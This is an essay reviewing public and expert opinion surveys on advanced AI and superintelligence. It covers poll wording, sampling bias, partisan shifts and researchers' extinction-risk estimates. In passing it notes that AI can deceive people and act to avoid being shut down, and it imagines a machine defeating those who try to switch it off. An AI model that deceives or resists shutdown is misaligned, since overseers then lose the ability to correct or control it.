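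*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports a correlation of 0.69 between how good people expected the outcome of such technology to be and how much they supported developing it. Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so expectations account for about half of the variation in support. The rest comes from other considerations or from answers people gave without much thought.

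By 2023 many more Americans had used a chatbot, and pollsters were asking blunter questions. In a special edition of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey that year, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 63 percent of respondents supported banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans and 69 percent supported a six-month pause in AI development. The median respondent expected superintelligence in five years.

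AIMS respondents were no more favorable toward Kurzweil's alternative, in which people keep up with the machines by merging with them. Seventy-two percent supported a global ban on robot-human hybrids, and 59 percent opposed uploading minds to computers.

Surveys found 27 percent opposition in 2018 and 63 percent in 2023, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the questions differed. Zhang and Dafoe described a machine that beats the median worker and offered a neutral answer, while AIMS asked about banning something smarter than humans. Figures on extinction also vary widely. AIMS found 52 percent concerned that AI might end the human race, a YouGov poll in March 2025 found 37 percent, and Quinnipiac's 2026 figure for a threat to human survival was 73 percent. These gaps probably reflect differences in wording and samples more than changes in opinion.

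Polls that repeat a question are safer evidence. When Pew first asked in 2021 whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned or more excited, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026, according to Roser, the ratio was more than five to one (52 percent to 9 percent). Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes a faster change in Quinnipiac's polls, where the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

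The decline was uneven. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. AI became far more capable throughout this period, so its abilities alone do not determine whether people like it.

### Who is more favourable

Men, richer people and graduates view AI more favourably than women, poorer people and those who left education early. The table shows the percentage of each group who supported developing AI and high-level machine intelligence in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, and industry funding for AI research in the 2025 Wisconsin survey.

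| Group | AI, 2018 | High-level machine intelligence, 2018 | Industry funding of AI research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 39 | 60 |
| Women | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Highest income bracket | 59 | 47 | 68 |
| Lowest income bracket | 33 | 24 | 46 |
| Four-year degree | 57 | – | 61 |
| High school or less | 29 | – | 39 |
| Programming experience | 58 | 45 | – |
| No programming experience | 31 | 23 | – |

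The highest bracket started at $100,000 a year in 2018 and $200,000 in 2025, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but the gaps are similar.

These surveys suggest that women fear advanced AI more than men do, although some writers had suggested that the fear is mainly male. Bryson Gillette's survey suggests the same. Of the people who would let companies build superhuman AI in the normal way or as fast as possible, 66 percent were men. If men made up half the sample, that is about 21 percent of men and 11 percent of women. Still, about 58 percent of men and 70 percent of women wanted nobody to build it before it is safe, if ever.

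The income gap conflicts with Jones's expectation that poor people would gamble more readily on AI, but that expectation assumes everyone gets a share of the new wealth. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that groups whose jobs are easier to automate are less enthusiastic about AI. If poor people expect to lose their wages and doubt that anyone will make up the loss, their caution is consistent with Jones's calculations.

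In 2018, people with a four-year degree liked AI much more than other people did. But among people who liked AI equally well, those with a degree were more likely to oppose high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do nearly every job.

Hardly anything in the polls suggests that older people want superhuman AI sooner, as Bostrom's model implies they should. In Bryson Gillette's survey, respondents who rejected superhuman AI or wanted proof of safety tended to be older than those happy to proceed. However, nobody told respondents that they might die as a result of delay, so the survey did not test how they would weigh that risk.

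The youngest adults are not especially keen on AI either. In the Wisconsin survey, 57.4 percent of people aged 18 to 25 gave AI one of the top two ratings for risk to society, compared with 44.1 percent of those aged 65 or over. People aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to see large benefits. The youngest group in Bryson Gillette's survey runs from 18 to 34, so its young enthusiasts may have been mostly in their late twenties and early thirties. Unlike students, they would have had time to start a career and would not be worrying about whether they will have one.

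Party differences over AI have reversed. In 2018 Democrats supported AI more than Republicans, other things being equal. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* dates the change to the past two years. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called its risks very serious.

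Some people's opinions on slowing AI down may depend on what they think of President Trump, who opposes it. If so, these opinions could reverse again under another president. Support for rules has been less partisan. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

Whether more knowledgeable people are more favourable depends on how researchers measure knowledge. Bryson Gillette asked respondents 16 questions about what AI can do. Among those who got at least 12 right, 72 percent wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it is safe, compared with 49 percent of those who got 7 or fewer. But when people rated their own knowledge, the pattern reversed. More than a third of those content to let companies proceed called their knowledge advanced or expert, while most of those who were not content claimed only basic knowledge or none.

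The choice of quiz questions partly guaranteed that high scorers would be more worried about AI. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which gives anyone who knows it a reason to worry. A quiz about AI's uses in predicting protein structures and reading tumour scans might have given the highest scores to more optimistic people. People's ratings of their own knowledge are no better a measure, since an enthusiast who uses a chatbot every day can easily mistake familiarity for understanding.

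### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup and Microsoft surveyed people in 37 countries and found that negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. In most countries, people felt good about AI and expected it to improve life in their country.

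People who use AI more generally trust it more and feel better about it. Yet worry is high in several rich countries where AI is common, including the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Ireland. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that researchers cannot tell from the data whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more. He also suspects that some answers reflect general anxiety. That could explain the result in Palestine, where people were living through a war. Gault notes that Israel used AI to choose targets in that war.

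People in poorer countries may also have more to gain from AI. A chatbot that gives passable medical advice is a larger improvement for someone who lives far from a doctor than for someone in Amsterdam. If that explains their enthusiasm, it is more puzzling that richer Americans are keener on AI than poorer ones. People may judge AI by whether they expect it to leave them better or worse off, and many people in growing economies may be more hopeful about this than many poorer Americans, who expect to lose out. The surveys described here do not test this explanation.

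Feeling good about AI is also different from wanting a singularity. The Gallup survey covered whether people had heard of AI, how often they used it, how they felt about it, what effect they expected it to have and whether they trusted its information. Someone in Asia who likes using a translation app might be as alarmed by a superintelligence as an American would be.

### The missing question about curiosity

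Pollsters have asked about jobs, cures, wars and extinction, but rarely whether people are curious to see what a superintelligence would do or discover. The closest items are in Bryson Gillette's list of reasons to build superhuman AI. "Solving all major scientific challenges" was the most popular, at 67 percent, and 56 percent approved of space exploration and colonisation. Expanding human abilities and consciousness came last, with 53 percent calling it a good reason and 23 percent a bad one.

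These answers are only weak evidence of curiosity, because each item combines knowledge with its uses. A person may want scientists to solve a problem in chemistry because she wants to understand it or because she wants a better battery. The figures are lower for space and consciousness, which offer more wonder and fewer household benefits, possibly because most people care more about usefulness. But space colonisation sounds expensive and altering consciousness sounds dangerous, so the difference could have nothing to do with curiosity.

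The Wisconsin survey also asked about the unintended outcomes of using AI in science and technology. Most respondents (51.7 percent) agreed that some would be valuable, but even more (69.5 percent) agreed that some would be harmful.

A better question would leave out practical benefits such as cures and money. Pollsters could ask people for their Faust parameter, which is the risk of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for answers alone.

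## How samples, sponsors and wording change poll answers

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll that asked American voters twice about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. Sixty-three percent chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation, and 21 percent chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Few people have thought much about superintelligence, so poll results depend heavily on how pollsters ask, and also on whom they ask.

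### Volunteers and random samples

In September 2025 the science news website Live Science asked its readers whether humanity should let AI reach the singularity. Its article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 1,787 readers had answered. Forty-six percent wanted to stop AI development now, and 30 percent wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed. Nine percent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5 percent thought it did not matter because a singularity would never happen.

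The site's readers chose whether to vote, and people with strong feelings are more likely to do so. If 30 percent of readers wanted to stop AI and were twice as likely to vote as everyone else, the poll would show 60/(60 + 70), or 46 percent, in favor of stopping it, and collecting more votes would not correct the error.

With a probability sample, pollsters can estimate how far a result might be off by chance. If a share *p* of *n* people give an answer, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,787 people and a share near one half, that is 2.3 percentage points. The formula assumes random selection, so it does not apply to the Live Science poll.

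In both Live Science's reader poll and Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, about three quarters of respondents wanted to stop AI or slow it down. However, 46 percent of Live Science's respondents wanted to stop it, compared with 30 percent of Quinnipiac's. The questions differed and the polls were a year apart, so self-selection may explain only part of the gap.

Many commercial polls fall between these two methods. The AI Policy Institute recruited its 1,007 voters from opt-in panels, groups of people who have signed up to take surveys online. It then weighted their answers to match the electorate by sex, race, education, age and 2024 vote. If a sample has half as many older men as it should, each one counts double. But weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as comfort with computers.

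Surveys disagree about whether younger people view AI more favorably than older people, and one reason may be that young people who join online panels are unusually fond of technology. The AI Policy Institute, which used web panels, found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 or over. Blue Rose Research (2026), which also used web panels, found younger people slightly more optimistic than older ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which uses a probability-based panel, found the reverse in summer 2026. Forty-seven percent of its respondents under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 or over. In a Fox News poll that Balara describes, voters under 30 were also more likely than the oldest voters to want slower development. The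 surveys also asked different questions, which may account for some of the disagreement.

### Three polls and the people behind them

In 2023 several headlines reported that 63 percent of American voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, paid for the poll, and YouGov interviewed 1,118 voters online. A press release on the poll, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, says the institute wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act.

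PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* quotes the question as "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence", yet describes the 63 percent as wanting to prevent it. Someone who would accept superintelligence after twenty years of safety research could support a delay but not prevention. The quoted wording also presupposes regulation and omits what people would lose by waiting, both of which probably raised the figure. Sixteen percent disagreed and 21 percent did not know.

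In September 2026 Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, with 63 percent support among Republicans. The article names no client for the poll. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, last updated in January 2024) warns that Data for Progress may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results; withholding less convenient results can mislead readers even if the published polls are accurate.

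According to Common Dreams, voters were judging a proposal to "temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit" superintelligent programs. Because this combined two policies, a person who wanted only the pause might well have said yes to both. Support may also have depended on what voters thought the ban covered. Common Dreams describes programs that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also includes systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, only 17 percent of adults wanted a permanent ban on AI of roughly that kind.

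Bryson Gillette, which had also run the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Mousicos mentions no paying client. Bryson Gillette is a public affairs firm, so it benefits from publicity shortly before an election but has no obvious stake in which side wins the argument.

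The survey defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". Respondents may have associated strategy and persuasion with war and manipulation, and scientific research with cures. The word "companies" probably increased opposition, since most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies.

The 58 percent probably includes people who only want to wait until superhuman AI is safe, so it does not show that opposition has nearly doubled since 2025, when 30 percent chose "never."

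### Agreement bias

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents. If a fifth of respondents agree with anything and the rest are evenly divided, 60 percent will agree with a statement and 60 percent with its opposite.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of several statements that invite agreement. One is that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Eighty-four percent agreed, but respondents who doubted the risk had no easy way to say so while still supporting action by Congress. Eighty-two percent agreed with another statement, that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Even if a fifth of the sample would have agreed with anything, more than three quarters of the rest also agreed, so the bias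 towards agreement could inflate this majority but not create it.

The effect can be much larger when people have to compare AI with other dangers. In a 2017 poll that AI Impacts lists, 50 percent agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from several options. Only 4 percent chose AI, although it had become much better known since 2017.

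University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 64.4 percent of respondents thought using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human, but only 39.7 percent thought it would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't. If agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, were the main influence on these answers, the two figures would have been closer.

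### Answers made up on the spot

A person who has never considered a question may still answer it, to be polite or to finish the survey. This is easy to see with numerical questions. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1 percent. In June, Rethink Priorities asked about the chance of extinction by 2100, and the median was 15 percent.

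The public is very unlikely to have become fifteen times more pessimistic in three months. Public First had offered six possible answers, of which 1 percent was the third lowest, and people with no estimate of their own may choose an answer near the middle of a list.

Researchers can check whether people are making up answers by asking them the same questions again. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. Their answers about AI's likely effect on the United States had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would be a perfect match and random answers would give about 0. Their reports of how often they used AI were hardly more consistent, at 0.66, even though that question was about their own behaviour. Most Americans therefore seem to have a real opinion of AI in general, though not a very firm one.

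This evidence is less reassuring for polls about a singularity. The 0.64 figure covers only 1,089 people, apparently because it excludes anyone who was unsure in either round, and unsure people are the most likely to guess. Annenberg also did not ask about superintelligence, and people have had far less chance to form an opinion about that than about the chatbots they use.

Pollsters supply definitions because respondents otherwise answer about different things. When YouGov asked in August 2023 what kind of AI came to mind first, 20 percent said robots and 13 percent said tools that generate text. But a person who first learns about superintelligence from a survey has little to go on except the pollster's description. Bryson Gillette's 2025 respondents, for instance, had just read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks, so their answers are best understood as reactions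 to that description.

### Opinions that do not decide votes

AI was a low-salience issue for Americans in 2023, meaning one that people have opinions about but rarely think about or vote on. In May, 61 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk. Within weeks, Rethink Priorities found that only 8 percent worried about AI's negative effects "a lot" or "nearly all the time" in their daily lives. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that fewer than 1 percent considered AI the most important political issue.

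AI gets much more attention now, but voters still have other priorities. In Emerson College Polling's July survey, *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 84 percent of likely voters chose threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their top issue. The remaining 16 percent covered every other subject, including AI.

A voter can sincerely oppose superintelligence and still choose a candidate because of food prices. Bryson Gillette's 58 percent therefore does not support the suggestion in Mousicos's headline that the issue could affect the midterm elections. Pollsters could test this by asking people whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked over the candidate's position on superintelligence.

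Data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, may influence more votes than superintelligence does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in early spring, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Common Dreams partly credits fears about data centres for William Lawrence's victory in a Democratic primary in Michigan. People can see a data centre and may blame it for their electricity bills, whereas superintelligence is still hypothetical.

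### Which findings survive a change of wording

The table shows how support for restraint varied in 2023, in percent. AI Impacts lists all five results.

| Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, after a message supporting it (YouGov, April) | 69 | 13 |
| Six-month pause, in a modified survey (YouGov, April) | 58 | 23 |
| Pause on research, after arguments for and against (Rethink Priorities, April) | 51 | 25 |
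| Legally enforced pause on advanced research (AI Policy Institute, July) | 49 | 25 |
| Ban on new AI research (Public First, March) | 24 | 48 |

The size of the majority for a pause depended on the wording, but supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even in the least favourable version. Rethink Priorities suggested that its figure was lower than YouGov's because its wording was more neutral. A ban on research was unpopular. Support for a ban in 2026 was just as sensitive to wording, falling by 42 points when the AI Policy Institute offered voters safety measures instead. The institute deserves credit for publishing that comparison, but it lobbies for safety standards, so the result also suits its aims.

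In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed research from North America and Europe for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They found general support for careful management of AI, but mixed evidence on whether people felt more positive or negative about it.

By November 2026 the evidence on how people felt about AI was less mixed. Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. A single loaded question therefore cannot explain the result.

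Different wording can also change the balance of answers. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, and 44 percent were optimistic while 41 percent were pessimistic. In the same survey, 57 percent said AI was moving too fast and 2 percent said too slowly. Some people may be optimistic because they expect somebody to slow AI down.

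The most reliable finding is that people want AI developed cautiously. In an AP-NORC poll, eight times as many people said AI was developing too fast as said it was developing too slowly, and in Fox News's December 2025 poll, voters preferred careful development to rapid development by four to one. The Fox News question probably exaggerates the majority, because people content with the present pace had to choose between the two. Pessimism about AI varies more with a question's wording, and support for a permanent ban depends most on which other options are offered.

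### Using AI while wanting to restrain it

Most Americans now use AI, even though it worries them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 79 percent had used it at least once in the past month, and 34 percent had used it many times or almost every day. The table compares the percentages of these frequent users who hold various views with those of people who used AI less.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
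|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the United States | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| Expect AI to be bad for the United States | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| Expect AI to harm employment | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Expect AI to harm privacy | 68 | 69 | 69 |

Heavy AI users are more hopeful overall. In the spring survey, 72 percent of them expected AI to benefit medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users. But they are just as worried about jobs and privacy, and most want more regulation, so frequent use does not seem to turn people into accelerationists.

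Between spring and summer, the share of heavy users who expected AI to be good for the country rose from 23 to 29 percent. The heavy users were not all the same people in both surveys, so the rise does not show that using AI made them more favourable. Their number in the sample fell from 546 to 483, and those who cut back may have been less enthusiastic. Annenberg interviewed most respondents twice, so it could check whether individuals who started using AI more also became more favourable.

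Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but this works only for things that were among the options. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter is choosing between help and no help. She may want that help and still be horrified by the idea of a machine that could run the world without her.

A chatbot user who opposes superintelligence would do little to prevent it by cancelling her subscription. She would lose all the benefit of the chatbot, and the company would lose one of its millions of customers. A law would restrain every company at once, so she can consistently use the chatbot and vote for the law, just as a commuter can drive to work and vote for a tax on cars. Her subscription does help pay for more powerful systems, so she may bring a singularity slightly closer without welcoming it.

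Many of the non-users in Annenberg's survey were probably not resisting AI, since 47 percent of them had heard little or nothing about it.

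## What AI researchers and other experts say

AI researchers are more hopeful about advanced AI than the public is, and much less willing to ban it. Yet more than a third of those surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or higher. Researchers need less explanation of superintelligence than most people do, but the results of surveying them also depend on how questions are worded and who responds.

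### The early surveys

In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention Michie's poll before presenting their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013. They first published it in a short version in 2014. They wrote to about 549 people, drawn from two sets of conferences, a Greek professional association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI, and 170 replied.

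Respondents had to suppose that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table shows each group's average answers.

| Group | Replied | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 49% | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
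| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 65% | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most cited authors | 29% | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 31% | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Adding the last two columns for all respondents gives the survey's best-known result, a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This is an average of people's probabilities, so it does not mean that 31 percent of experts expected things to go badly. It also depends on who responded. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, while the Greek researchers and the most cited authors together supplied 55 and put the chance of a bad outcome at about 20 percent.

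Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, which probably explains why so many of the participants replied. They describe the conference groups as theoretical and the other two as technical, but most people at the AGI conferences did technical work too. The AGI participants differed in believing that the field should return to pursuing general intelligence. They gave a 52 percent probability to the two extreme outcomes, compared with 28 percent from the most cited authors. People who take very powerful machines seriously seem to expect either a wonderful result or a terrible one.

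### What 2,778 researchers expected

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts put similar questions to many more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Most questions went to only some of them, to keep the survey short.

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again assumed that such machines would exist and divided a 100 percent probability among five outcomes. Most (68.3 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Thirty-eight percent put that chance at 10 percent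 or more, and one in ten put it at 25 percent or more.

One argument for an intelligence explosion is that AI could do nearly all research and so make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. The median response from the researchers surveyed was that this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly right. But their median estimate was only a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

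Respondents were asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, which was the closest question to whether they would hurry or delay a singularity. Faster progress was chosen by 38.4 percent, including 15.6 percent who wanted it much faster. Another 34.7 percent chose slower progress, including 4.8 percent who wanted it much slower, and 26.9 percent preferred the current speed.

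Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, so their answers are a good guide to what researchers would like, but not to what they would do if they feared a rival would pull ahead.

Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so some of the researchers who opposed a slower pace must have wanted more work on safety. Just over half also thought getting an AI to do what people want, rather than just what they ask for, was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

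These answers are three years old, and AI has since improved much faster than the respondents expected. They thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof of one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, arrived in November 2026. Researchers who have been that surprised may now want a different pace than they did in 2023, though it is hard to say whether they would want it faster or slower.

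### Optimists who fear extinction

In the AI Impacts survey, 48 percent of the optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

Suppose a researcher gives a 65 percent chance to good outcomes, 20 percent to neutral ones, 10 percent to bad ones and 5 percent to extinction. She counts as an optimist, and she can consistently give some chance to extinction because she doesn't know which outcome will happen. Her hope and fear may have the same cause, since a machine that could out-think every medical researcher might cure most diseases, but might also use that ability to defeat anyone who tried to switch it off. If she is unsure whether developers can control such a machine, she should give substantial odds to both extremes and less to anything in between.

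Whether she should welcome the machine depends on how she values the outcomes as well as on her probabilities. If she ignores the neutral and moderately bad outcomes, the gamble is worth taking as long as extinction is less than 13 times (65/5) as bad as a good outcome is good. Whether she thinks it is that bad will depend largely on how much weight she gives to future generations.

The median answer of 5 percent is also close to the highest risk that a fairly cautious person should accept for faster growth alone in Charles Jones's model, though the model supports accepting a far higher risk for a longer life. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5 percent could therefore disagree about going ahead because one expects much longer lives.

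### How wording changes the odds

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly, using different versions of the question for different respondents. When they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same thing, the median answer was 10 percent.

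Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. No individual made this mistake, because each person saw only one version of the question. But naming a specific cause seems to have doubled the typical answer, perhaps because it made the danger easier to imagine.

The choice between mean and median also matters. For the version of the question about AI advances in general, the mean was 16 percent, three times the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities. A journalist could accurately report either number as what AI researchers think.

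Forecasts of timing varied even more. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance that it would exist by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. Although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, the combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation.

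Grace and colleagues also mention a related study of college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Still, 5 percent is best read as a sign that the typical researcher takes the danger seriously, not as a measurement of the risk.

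The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts every month, revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in how it presented one question. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the report had treated the predictions as probabilities. The two differ because a panelist who is certain that a fifth of her colleagues will call progress "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that it will be.

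### Who replies

Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than others, the survey exaggerates how worried the field is. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only vaguely in its invitations and offering a $50 reward. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias where they checked.

The low response rate makes the percentages uncertain. Still, 38 percent of the roughly 2,700 people who answered the question about outcomes gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. That is more than 1,000 published AI researchers, even if nobody else in the field agreed.

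Müller and Bostrom worried about the opposite bias, that people who considered the whole subject confused would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had spoken at one of their conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied to answer, and three did. Those three did not generally expect intelligent machines later than the other respondents did, but three people are far too few to rule out this bias.

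*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the researchers who answered a 2019 survey with those who did not. Those who answered had less influential publication records and were more likely to work at universities. If the same is true of other surveys, they miss many of the company researchers closest to building a superintelligence.

### Experts and the public side by side

Comparisons between experts and the public are most reliable when pollsters ask both groups the same questions. Pew Research Center did this in surveys published in 2025, which covered 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts found through conference programmes. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

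The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same 20 years in April and May 2026. Its panel also includes superforecasters, most of whom earned the name by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June, reports that 57.5 percent of the experts, 69.8 percent of the superforecasters and 42 percent of the public thought a positive effect was likely.

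The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is more than twice as high as Pew's. AI had not become more popular between the two surveys, so the members of the public who answer the institute's long forecasting surveys are probably unusual. The measured gap between experts and the public is 39 points or 16, depending on which sample of the public is used.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI systems that could see, hear or feel from their own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Sixty-six percent of the researchers and 41 percent of the public disagreed with an outright government ban on such systems, while 31 percent of the public wanted one.

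In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published surveys of its own staff and of American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Jones, whose model of extinction and growth appears above, worked on the surveys.

The table brings these results together, in percent.

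| Statement | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the United States over 20 years will be positive (Pew) | 56 | 17 |
| The same (Forecasting Research Institute) | 58 | 42 |
| Disagree that governments should ban AI with subjective experience (Dreksler and colleagues) | 66 | 41 |
| Developers should never build such AI (Dreksler and colleagues) | 17 | 41 |
| Governments should regulate such AI now (Dreksler and colleagues) | 41 | 66 |
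| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher and colleagues) | 91 | 39 |

The last row covers what people expect rather than what they want, and experts disagree about that too. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work. The institute's median expert, by contrast, gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected it in 2050 if it happened. AGI here meant a reasonably cheap system that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all work that is not mainly physical.

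Few of the institute's experts expected anything like a singularity soon. On average, they gave an 11 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans, and a 24 percent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture. They thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity. Nine months earlier, they had expected slightly less impact.

### Does knowledge explain the gap?

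In the AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Anthropic's surveys give some support to a version of this view. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean account of the research, notes that staff and the public mostly agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Employed adults expected AI to be able to do an average of 28 percent of their work by 2030, while staff expected it to be able to do 75 percent of theirs.

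Experience may account for the difference, since someone who has watched AI change the work in her own office will find it easier to believe that the same will happen elsewhere. Fifty-nine percent of staff said that AI cut the time a task takes by at least three quarters, compared with 26 percent of the adults who used AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

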